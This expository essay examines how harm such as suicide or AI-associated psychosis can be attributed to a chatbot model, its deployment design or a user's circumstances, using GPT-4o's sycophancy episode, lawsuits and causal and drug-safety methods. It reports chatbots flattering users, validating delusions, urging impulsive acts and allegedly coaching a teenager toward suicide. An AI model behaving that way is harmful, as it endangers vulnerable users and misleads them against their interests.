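# Attributing harm to an AI model, to its deployment or to the conditions around it

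## What is being attributed, and to what

Some people who talk with a chatbot for months come to serious harm. They die by suicide, or they become convinced of false things and can no longer work or live with their families. Attribution is the attempt to work out how much of such a harm came from the chatbot's replies, how much from the way a company built and offered the product, and how much from the rest of the person's life. The family and the company usually disagree after reading the same saved conversations, with the family blaming the chatbot and the company pointing to the person's history.

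In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in California, accuse the company of design choices that put engagement ahead of safety and allege that its chatbot, ChatGPT, acted as a "suicide coach" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A chatbot that makes someone's long-standing suicidal thoughts worse can still be at fault, though evidence of its bad replies does not show that the person would otherwise have lived.

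Most of the evidence concerns suicide and psychosis. Suicidal ideation means thinking about or planning one's own death; many more people have such thoughts than act on them. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its best-known signs are hallucinations (perceiving what is not there) and delusions (false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them, such as being the target of a plot or having a divine mission). AI-associated psychosis means psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use, whether or not that use caused them. The press and some researchers shorten the term to "AI psychosis". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, treat it as a provisional label, not a diagnosis, and note that available accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations.

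### How a model becomes a product

The Raines' accusation contains one claim about what the chatbot wrote and another about what the company decided. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how such a product is made.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model can predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. The model can then continue text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer uses post-training to make it a useful one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the company's method. Staff first fine-tune the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and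 training adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written principles, and whether users like it, and how much each signal counts affects how the model behaves.

Rewarding a model for answers people like is known to encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the people who rate the answers. People prefer information that fits what they already believe, and they reason their way towards comfortable conclusions, so they tend to give higher marks to answers that validate them. A thumbs-up is also only a proxy for the developer's real aim, which is something like the user's long-term good, and training hard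 for the proxy can miss that aim. Dohnány and colleagues call this proxy failure. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful situations.

Once training ends, chats do not change the weights, which stay the same until the company ships an update. The company can change everything around them from day to day. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users normally do not see. It can give the chatbot a persona, with a name, a character and a manner of speaking. It sets age limits and may try to enforce them. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had introduced software in most markets to predict which users are under 18. The company may also run filters, separate programs that scan messages for dangerous content. Dohnány and colleagues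 point out that filters catch overt statements, such as a mention of suicide, but tend to miss slower changes, such as a belief that grows a little with each exchange.

Memory is the feature that matters most for long use. The software saves details from earlier chats and adds them to the model's input with the user's new message, so the same weights produce a different reply. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that ChatGPT can then behave "as if it has recall over prior conversations", and he thought this made a huge difference to how the product works. Users can also change the input by writing custom instructions or choosing a friendlier tone from a menu.

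A single model can be used in many products. OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which lets other firms' software send text to a model and receive its replies, and Microsoft offers some of the same models through its Azure cloud service. When OpenAI withdrew several models from ChatGPT in February 2026, Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked on Microsoft's help forum whether the Azure copy used in a live product would also be retired. Each firm that builds on a model sets its own instructions and limits, so the same model can serve as a tutor in one app and a girlfriend in another.

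A companion app is a product whose chatbot plays a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. Replika and Character.AI are the usual examples. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) mentions a suit much like the Raines', *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a family filed against the maker of Character.AI in the autumn of 2024. General chatbots often fill the same role. Estimates of how many people turn to them for company, emotional support or advice about relationships range from 2% to 24%, according to Dohnány and colleagues. The wide range shows how little this use has been measured.

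### The three layers

Possible causes of a harm sort fairly well by where they sit.

*Model behaviour* is what a trained model tends to say or do given a certain input. Examples are telling a user that his new formula will change mathematics, dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects, and responding to a message of despair with sympathy but no mention of help.

*Deployment design* is everything a company builds or decides around the model: instructions, memory, personas, age limits, crisis features, testing, marketing and release. Examples include a memory feature that carries a delusion from one chat into the next and an age check that accepts whatever age a child gives.

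*Surrounding conditions* are the user's circumstances and what society provides, including isolation, illness, drugs, family, and access to care and to lethal means. Someone who has slept badly for weeks or waited months for therapy brings those problems to the conversation whichever chatbot they use.

Real cases mix the model, its deployment and the conditions around it. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy, but she was also short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant. They regard AI-associated psychosis as an interaction between person, platform and context, and allow that an illness already under way may instead drive someone to heavy chatbot use. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which the user's belief shapes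 the chatbot's reply, and the reply strengthens the belief. The model, deployment and conditions are still distinct in such a loop, but nobody can tell from the transcript how much each contributed.

Some items, such as personas, are hard to sort. A persona is part of the deployment's design when it consists of instructions, but training can also fix one in the weights. OpenAI has done both. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes an update meant to improve the model's default personality, and the remedies OpenAI promises there include changes to both training and system prompts. A workable test is to ask whether the trait would remain with a different model behind the same product, in which case it belongs to the deployment rather than the model.

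When a company releases a model that did badly in tests, the fault that the tests found is model behaviour and the decision to release the model is deployment design. A user's isolation can move between layers over time. The user may be isolated before the first chat, or may become more isolated because of the chats. The Raines allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from the people who supported him. If so, his isolation was partly a result of the product, and counting it only as a surrounding condition would leave out the product's effect.

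Intent is separate from the layers to which harm can be attributed, though it is often treated as one of them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, citing sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and build dependency. OpenAI describes the worst known episode of sycophancy as an accident of training. On both accounts, the flattering replies are model behaviour and the company trained the model.

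### GPT-4o, from release to retirement

That outbreak happened in GPT-4o, the model at the centre of much of the dispute. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced it on 13 May 2024 as the company's new flagship, able to work with text, sound and images. The name covers more than one set of weights. By the start of May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness, so chat logs from different months may show different behaviour under the same model name.

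OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in stages, according to dated notes in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In February 2024 it began testing saved memories, which are particular facts that ChatGPT keeps about a user. On 10 April 2025 it started giving paying subscribers a broader version that draws on all their past conversations. Free users started getting a lighter version, with short-term continuity between chats, on 3 June 2025.

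On 24 and 25 April, two weeks after the change to memory, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it, in the company's words, "noticeably more sycophantic". As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

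In OpenAI's tests before launch, scores on prepared questions looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it soon called wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff made a first repair to the deployment by changing the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April, they began to repair the model itself by restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

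The timing makes attribution difficult, because a paying user whose conversations took a bad turn at the end of April 2025 may have received a new memory feature and a new version of the model within about two weeks. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The faulty update was live for less than a week, so it cannot alone have caused a harm that built up over months. People at the company had been discussing sycophancy risks in GPT-4o for a while before the update, and its withdrawal does not show that the versions before and after it were free of the fault.

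OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying subscribers after strong objections from users, some of whom had grown attached to it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Customers on business and education plans kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

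By the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI gave no headcount, but 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues report for 2025 would be 700,000 people. The model is still available to developers outside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's published schedule, the remaining text versions will shut down on 14 January 2027, eleven months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Until then, other companies can run the same weights in their own apps, with their own personas and safeguards.

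### Cause, accountability and prevention

People who argue about these cases often treat three questions as one: what caused the harm, who should be held responsible for it, and where a change would prevent the most future harm.

Whether something caused a harm is a factual question, even when it is hard to answer. The answer depends on what would have happened to this person, or to users in general, if the model, the product or the circumstances had been different.

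Accountability depends on what caused the harm, but also on a company's duties, its promises and what it knew. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge in the eight state suits is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. That charge is about what the company told the public, and it does not require proof of what caused any one death.

Choosing a preventive measure means estimating what it would cost and how many people it would reach. Olisaeloka and colleagues decline to name a single cause of AI-associated psychosis, but they list measures to prevent it: audits for sycophancy before release, prompts to take a break during long sessions, and, for patients, more sleep, less drug use and more human company.

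The three questions can have different answers in the same case. An illness might be the main cause of a user's death, the company might be answerable for breaking a promise about safety, and changing the memory feature might be the step that would protect the most other users.

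## Stating the causal question: compared with what?

Nobody can answer "Did the chatbot cause it?" without specifying an alternative to compare with. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Nobody can observe it for a single person, so people who argue about a case often assume different counterfactuals without noticing.

Take an invented case. A man who lives alone comes to suspect that his employer is having him followed. Every night for two months he talks to a chatbot about it. The chatbot agrees with him and suggests new explanations for the cars outside his flat, and he ends up in hospital with a psychotic episode. Suppose that someone could replay those two months with one thing changed:

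- With a more cautious model, which questioned his story and suggested a doctor, he would have got help and stayed out of hospital.
- With the same model but no memory, he would have retold the story every night, heard the same agreement and fallen ill.
- With a search engine, he would have found a forum full of people who share his suspicions, and fallen ill at about the same time.
- With a friend to tell, he would have been at a doctor's within a week.

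The episode happened because the chatbot agreed with the man rather than questioning him, but it did not happen because he had a chatbot rather than a search engine.

"No chatbot" is the vaguest comparison because it leaves open what he would have done with his evenings instead. It amounts to the comparison with a search engine if he would have searched the web, and is closer to the comparison with a friend if he would have phoned his brother.

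The alternatives also test different layers. Swapping in a cautious model while keeping the same app and user tests model behaviour. Switching off memory tests deployment design, and giving the user a friend tests the surrounding conditions. Removing the chatbot changes both the model and the deployment, so it cannot separate their effects.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point out in *Counterfactual harm* that medicine has the same problem. "Was the treatment effective?" seems complete only because the listener assumes it means "compared with no treatment". They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Survival is 80% on both. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 did not harm a patient who took it and died, since that patient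 would have died without it. Compared with treatment 2, it probably did, because in their model 80% of such patients would have survived on treatment 2.

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by stating the contrast before they collect data. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Their main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not significant.

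That result concerns what a language model adds to a search engine, not how a model compares with no help at all. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial did not test the products as the public gets them. With only nine successes, the data are consistent with a success rate in the model group anywhere from a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Because the question is clear, readers at least know what the uncertainty is about.

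### When either cause would have been enough

Once someone has fixed the alternative, the simplest test of causation is the but-for test. A factor meets it if the harm would not have happened without that factor. Courts also start from this test, with additions covered in the later section on lawsuits.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the man in the invented case read the forum and talked to the chatbot, and either would have convinced him. Removing only one of them would not have prevented his episode, so by this test neither caused it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election won 11–0. Changing any one vote would not have changed the result, so by this test no vote helped cause the victory.

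The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a repair, the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with Halpern's own mathematical definition of cause. To apply the test, the investigator lists the conditions that actually held and looks for a set of them that was enough for the outcome. A factor in that set is a cause if the set would no longer be enough without it. In the invented case, the chatbot's agreement, the man's isolation and his lack of sleep were enough together, whatever the forum contained. Without the agreement, the other two would not have been enough, so the chatbot was a cause. The same steps show that the forum was also a cause.

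The repaired test can still mislead when one sufficient cause takes effect before another. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw was also enough to break the bottle, so a careless use of the test counts it as a cause even though his rock did no damage. The remedy is to record whose rock hit, hold that fact fixed, and then ask what difference each throw made. For the man with the forum and the chatbot, this means finding out whether the forum had convinced him before the chatbot became involved.

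### Component causes

Epidemiologists have their own version of the sufficient set. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and they call each condition in the set a component cause. Textbooks draw each sufficient cause as a pie with its component causes as slices. One disease can have many different sufficient causes.

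*Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces the idea to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, for whom a cause can be a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce a result, even if other sets can produce it too. A sycophantic model would fit this description. Most people who use one stay well, and psychotic episodes also happen without one, but it can still be a cause of particular episodes.

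A component cause looks stronger when the other causes it needs are common. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that turns chickens' legs yellow and requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer owns only that breed, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and blames the diet. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between the genes and the corn.

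Similarly, a psychiatrist whose patients all use the same chatbot app may notice that the isolated ones fare worst, and will tend to blame isolation. A researcher who gives different models to equally isolated people can find only differences between models.

### Four risks, worked through

The numbers below are invented. They give the yearly risk of a severe episode per 100,000 users.

| | Cautious model | Sycophantic model |
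|---|---|---|
| Not isolated | 2 | 3 |
| Isolated | 6 | 20 |

Assume that these differences are wholly causal, and for now that neither isolation nor a sycophantic model protects anyone.

Among isolated users of the sycophantic model, 20 in 100,000 have an episode. Giving them the cautious model would reduce that to 6, preventing 14 of the 20 cases (70%). Ending their isolation but keeping the sycophantic model would reduce it to 3, preventing 17 (85%). Each percentage is an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given cause, and the two add up to 155%.

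The arithmetic is right, and the surplus comes from counting some cases twice. Of the 20 cases, 2 would have happened with neither cause present. Isolation alone adds 4 (the difference between 6 and 2), and the sycophantic model alone adds 1 (the difference between 3 and 2). That accounts for 7. The other 13 occur only when both causes are present, and removing either one prevents all 13. The model's 14 cases are therefore its own 1 plus the shared 13, and isolation's 17 are its own 4 plus the same 13. (If one user in the group would have fallen ill from either cause alone, the number needing both rises to 14, but the percentages stay the same.)

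Rothman and Greenland give a similar made-up table for cancers of the head and neck, with rates of 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, 75% of the cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. They note that the sum of such shares has no upper limit. *The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's illustration of a lamp that needs a bulb, wiring, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Each of the five is fully responsible for the light, which adds up to "500% causality".

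In the 1970s, according to Rothman and Greenland, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes and objected that much less than 40% was left over. Their objection assumed that the shares can't total more than 100%, which is true only if every cancer has a single cause. It would be the same mistake to argue that the model can account for at most 15% of the episodes in the invented table because isolation accounts for 85%.

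The question "What percentage was the model's fault?" is therefore usually ill-posed. It would have an answer if the effects of the causes added up. If the bottom right figure had been 7 instead of 20, the model would account for one case, isolation for four and neither for two, with none left over. When causes interact, only the percentages for combinations of causes are sure to add up, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* divides cases this way. In the invented table, 10% of the 20 cases need neither cause, 20% need only isolation, 5% need only the sycophantic model, and 65% need both, a share that no calculation can divide between the two.

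A narrower question can be answered, namely how many of these cases the cautious model would have prevented if the users were just as isolated as they are. It would have prevented 14 of 20 among isolated users, but only 1 of 3 among the others. The share for the whole user base depends on how many users are isolated. If one user in ten is isolated, 49% of all episodes are attributable to the sycophantic model. If half are, 65% are attributable to it, though the model's weights are the same. Ranking possible remedies would require more than these four numbers, as a later section explains.

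### The probability of causation

Families want to know about one person, and rates describe groups. The probability of causation is the usual bridge. It is the chance that a person who was exposed and came to harm would have escaped the harm without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call it the probability of necessity. The common formula is

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

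where RR is the relative risk, the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. For isolated users in the table, RR is 20/6, or about 3.3, and the formula gives 0.70. This is the attributable fraction again, now applied to one member of the group.

The formula gives one half when the relative risk is 2, because the exposed group then has twice as many cases as it would have had anyway, so half of them are extra. Above 2, more than half are extra, and a randomly chosen case is more likely than not to be one of them. Courts have often used a relative risk of 2 as a threshold for that reason.

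The formula holds only if there is no confounding, meaning that the unexposed group shows what would have happened to the exposed group without the exposure. If people who are already becoming unwell are more likely to choose sycophantic apps, their risk would have been higher with any model, and the formula overstates the app's contribution. Tian and Pearl derive a correction, but calculating it requires experimental results as well as ordinary records of who used what and who fell ill.

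Even without confounding, the formula gives only a lower bound if the exposure also protects some people. Suppose that 6 isolated users in 100,000 would have an episode with the cautious model, as in the table, but that the sycophantic model's warmth would keep 3 of those 6 well. Then only 3 of the 20 episodes seen with the sycophantic model would have happened anyway, and the model caused the other 17, or 85%. The formula still gives 70% because the rates haven't changed. If the model protected all 6, it would have caused all 20 episodes. The true figure can therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%, and we can't narrow that range using the rates alone.

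For a given pair of rates, the more people a model has saved from an episode, the more of the remaining episodes it must have caused. This is awkward for a company that defends its product by pointing to the lonely people it has helped.

A relative risk below 2 does not rule out a product as the probable cause either. For users who are not isolated, the relative risk is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of causation of one third. Suppose three of these users fell ill with the sycophantic model and two would have fallen ill with the cautious one. If the sycophantic model protected one of those two, it caused two of the three episodes that occurred. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) warns against inferring a probability below one half from a relative risk below 2. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, gives the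 same warning and adds that the calculation assumes a plaintiff typical of the people in the studies.

Timing is another reason to treat the formula as a minimum. Rothman and Greenland count something as a cause if the disease would otherwise have come later. A user might have an episode in March with the sycophantic model but not until November with the cautious one. That user would be a case in both columns of a yearly table, so the comparison would miss the eight months of health they lost by using the sycophantic model.

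The reasoning so far assumes that hidden facts about each person determine what would happen with each model. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) considers outcomes that depend partly on chance. If only chance matters, with no hidden differences between users, the probability of causation equals 1 minus the risk without the exposure. For an isolated user in the table that is 99.994%, because a second run with the cautious model would have a new, independent 6 in 100,000 chance of an episode. A model that raised the risk only from 6 to 7 in 100,000 would get the same 99.994%, so the number is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Hidden differences between people almost certainly matter in psychosis, and Watson and Beckers show that the older bounds still hold in that case unless one adds further assumptions.

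### When a cause counts as a harm

Causing a bad outcome is not quite the same as harming someone. A passer-by who could have helped but walked on did not necessarily harm anyone. Under the comparative account, the most widely accepted among philosophers, an act harms a person if that person would have been better off without it.

Richens and colleagues quantify harm by comparing an action with a chosen default action. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how well off it leaves the person. For each way events might have gone, they calculate how much better off the person would have been under the default, counting zero if the default would have been no better. The harm is the average of these amounts.

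Suppose a year without an episode has utility 1 and a year with one has utility 0. If the sycophantic model protects nobody from an episode, the harm to an isolated user who had one while using it is 0.70 compared with the cautious model. The harm is zero compared with the sycophantic model itself, which a company might call the industry standard. The harm compared with no chatbot can't be calculated, because the table has no figure for people without one.

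The definition also counts harms and benefits separately, whereas an average shows only the difference between them. Per 100,000 isolated users, the sycophantic model does 14 units of harm and no good if it protects nobody, or 17 units of harm and 3 of good if it protects three of them. The net loss is 14 in both cases. Similarly, average survival is 80% on both treatments for the imaginary disease, but 10% of patients die on treatment 2 who would have lived with no treatment, while treatment 1 kills none.

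The main objection is that a default can miss a real harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient, who then has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is standard practice, the harm is zero because the doctor followed it, though the doctor plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline, that nothing is harmful compared with itself, and that anyone interested in the drug's own effect should compare it with no treatment. That answers the example, but the verdict still depends on who picks the baseline, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for picking one.

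Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, a choice harms someone if the person ends up below the default and making this choice rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. "Strict" harm also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. Their notion of cause lets an investigator hold actual facts fixed, as with Suzy's rock, so it can still identify a cause when a second threat would have done the harm if the first had not.

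If the default in the four-risk example is a year without an episode, choosing the sycophantic model over the cautious one harmed the user in each of the 14 cases that the cautious model would have prevented. Isolation also harmed the user in 13 of those cases, and the definition does not divide the harm between isolation and the choice of model. The choice of model did no harm in the remaining 6 cases, unless the chatbot set off an episode that something else was about to cause.

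The default utility separates harming from failing to help. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but in much of Europe it merely fails to benefit him. Similarly, whether a chatbot harms a despairing user by offering sympathy without mentioning help depends on what a user of that product could expect. Beckers and colleagues give no method for deciding this. They regard the flexibility as a strength, since reasonable people disagree about such things.

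Their verdicts also depend on which alternatives count. A self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, and its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over by the manufacturer's standard. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If its only other option was to do nothing, which would have injured him more, it harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both collisions. If alerting him counts as an option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. A chatbot company and a bereaved family could disagree in the same way over whether a more cautious model was a real option at the time, and the definition would identify their disagreement but not resolve it.

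Richens and colleagues object that the definition counts some harmless acts as harmful. In one of their examples, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so he dies either way. But if an investigator holds fixed that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have worked, so by the definition the officer harmed the soldier. They also criticise the numerical version that Beckers and colleagues set out in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which measures an outcome against the best available alternative. Treatment 1 then counts as harmful because treatment 2 would have saved some of the patients who died on treatment 1. By that standard, almost any chatbot reply before a disaster was harmful, because a better reply was nearly always available.

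### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern measure how decisive a cause was by its degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In the 11–0 election, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

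For the 13 users in the table who needed both causes, removing either the sycophantic model or the isolation would have prevented the episode, so each cause scores 1 and the total is 2. For a user who would have fallen ill from either cause alone, each cause scores 1/2. The score measures how close a cause came to being decisive, not its share of the blame. It is also an odd guide to a company's conduct, because the model's score halves if the user was so vulnerable that isolation would have been enough. Someone who knows only the table, and not which kind of case a given user was, can average the scores over the 20 episodes. If there were no users of the second kind, the averages are 0.70 for the model and 0.85 for isolation, the same overlapping fractions as before.

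The main weakness is that the result depends on how the investigator describes the case. In a simple description of the broken bottle, Suzy and Billy each score 1/2. If the description also records whose rock hit, Suzy scores 1 and Billy 0. If the investigator then refuses to consider a scenario in which Billy's throw misses, because he never misses, Suzy's score drops back to 1/2. Real cases involving sleep, drugs, a forum, a persona and a memory feature require far more of these choices.

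Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, though they think a moral judgement would need both. They also define a "degree of blame", which averages responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one has the only live bullet, the marksman who has it has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. The average can use what the agent actually believed or what the agent should have believed. These could give very different degrees of blame for OpenAI, which launched the April 2025 update of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy.

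## Judging a single case from records and chat logs

A psychiatrist with one patient and one chat log has no rates to put into a formula. Drug-safety specialists have dealt with the same problem for decades. When a doctor reports that a patient fell ill after taking a medicine, these specialists judge from the notes whether the medicine was responsible, using a fixed set of questions and a short scale of grades. Much of this method also applies to chatbots.

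### How drug-safety assessors grade a case

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, or UMC, which works with the World Health Organization (WHO), trains assessors to use four main grades, known as the WHO-UMC categories:

- *Certain*: the timing is plausible, no other disease or drug can explain the event, the patient's recovery after stopping points to the drug, and the event is a specific, recognised reaction. Unless the evidence is already convincing, the event must also have returned when the patient took the drug again.
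- *Probable*: the timing is reasonable, another cause is unlikely, and what happened after stopping fits.
- *Possible*: the timing is reasonable, but another disease or drug could also explain the event, or nobody knows what happened after stopping.
- *Unlikely*: the timing makes a link improbable, or another explanation is more likely.

Two further categories cover reports with too little information. Assessors usually start at "possible" or "probable" and move a step up or down if the criteria do not fit. UMC says that grading reduces disagreement between assessors but cannot prove that a drug caused an event or quantify how much the drug contributed.

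Under the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) rules for judging whether a drug caused an event, a case of psychosis can never be graded "certain". The UMC reserves that grade for distinctive events, such as a severe allergic reaction straight after a dose. Psychosis after weeks of chatbot use can look just like psychosis after sleepless nights or stimulants, so the case would stay below "certain" even if the psychosis came back every time the person returned to the chatbot.

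The Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in 1981, assigns points to the same considerations. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs, lists the scale's ten questions and the points for each answer. An answer of "do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 | 0 | Reports exist, but few would call them conclusive |
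| 2. Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | Requires a date for the first symptom |
| 3. Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | Treatment often starts at the same time |
| 4. Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | Unethical to arrange |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | Often several could |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No real equivalent |
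| 7. Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | The illness can change the "dose" |
| 9. Did earlier exposure have a similar effect? | +1 | 0 | Usable |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | A clinician's observation counts |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

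Dose fails as a test of whether a chatbot caused harm because users, unlike patients on a prescribed drug, set their own dose. Someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania. An hour of chat is also not a fixed dose, since it may be about recipes or about a divine mission. The nearest thing to a placebo would be a bland chatbot that the user mistook for the usual one.

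A blood test is useful only when the chatbot's advice leads to a chemical exposure. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and hallucinated after he replaced salt with sodium bromide, following misinformation from a chatbot. A blood test can measure bromide but can't show who suggested taking it.

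Deliberate re-exposure would mean sending a recovered patient back to the chatbot to see whether the delusions returned. UMC notes that this is rarely ethical with drugs either. Some patients go back on their own, which is informative but uncontrolled. If questions 4, 6, 7 and 8 are all unanswered, the highest possible total is 8, so the case can be rated no higher than "probable".

Low grades are normal for drugs too. *Considering additive effects of polypharmacy* covers 424 adverse events among elderly people in long-term care. About half were rated "possible", nearly all the rest "doubtful", and only eight higher. In 80% of the events, several drugs tied for the top score. The scale is also less objective than a numerical score makes it look. According to LiverTox, two reviewers who scored 225 suspected cases of liver damage agreed on only 45% of them.

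### The same steps with a chatbot

Nobody seems to have published a chatbot version of either system. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* comes closest, with a scheme that sorts harms by the kind of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and features of the system. It does not grade causation. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, suggest that clinicians take a "technological history", just as they ask about drugs. The history covers which systems the patient uses and at what hours, how attached the patient has become, which decisions the replies influenced, and what happened during time away. Combined with the drug-safety questions, this gives a workable procedure:

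1. Obtain the whole log, with the saved memories, the custom instructions and the exact version of the model. Excerpts are unsafe because a family will tend to pick the worst replies and a company the most responsible ones. A name such as GPT-4o is not enough either, as it covers several versions.
2. Date the first symptoms and the first heavy use separately. The log can date the use. Relatives, colleagues, old emails and a phone's sleep data are better for dating the symptoms, which may have begun before the user typed anything odd.
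3. List the rival causes, including recreational drugs, sleep loss, prescribed medication, infection and earlier illness. Decide whether each could have produced the episode on its own or only made the person more vulnerable.
4. Trace each part of the delusion to the message where it first appears, and note who wrote that message. A belief that the model introduced is stronger evidence than one that it repeated. Record the replies that disagreed with the user or recommended help as well.
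5. Find out what happened when use stopped and when it resumed, and what else changed at the same time.
6. Grade each causal claim separately. A chatbot might have started an episode, made it worse, supplied its content or kept the person from treatment, and the evidence for these can differ a great deal.

The company may be the only one with some of the information the first step requires, such as the system prompt in use on a given day. Au Yeung and colleagues raise the possibility of secure logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that investigators could open after a serious incident. They acknowledge the loss of privacy, which is serious when people tell chatbots about their mental health.

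### When the illness comes first

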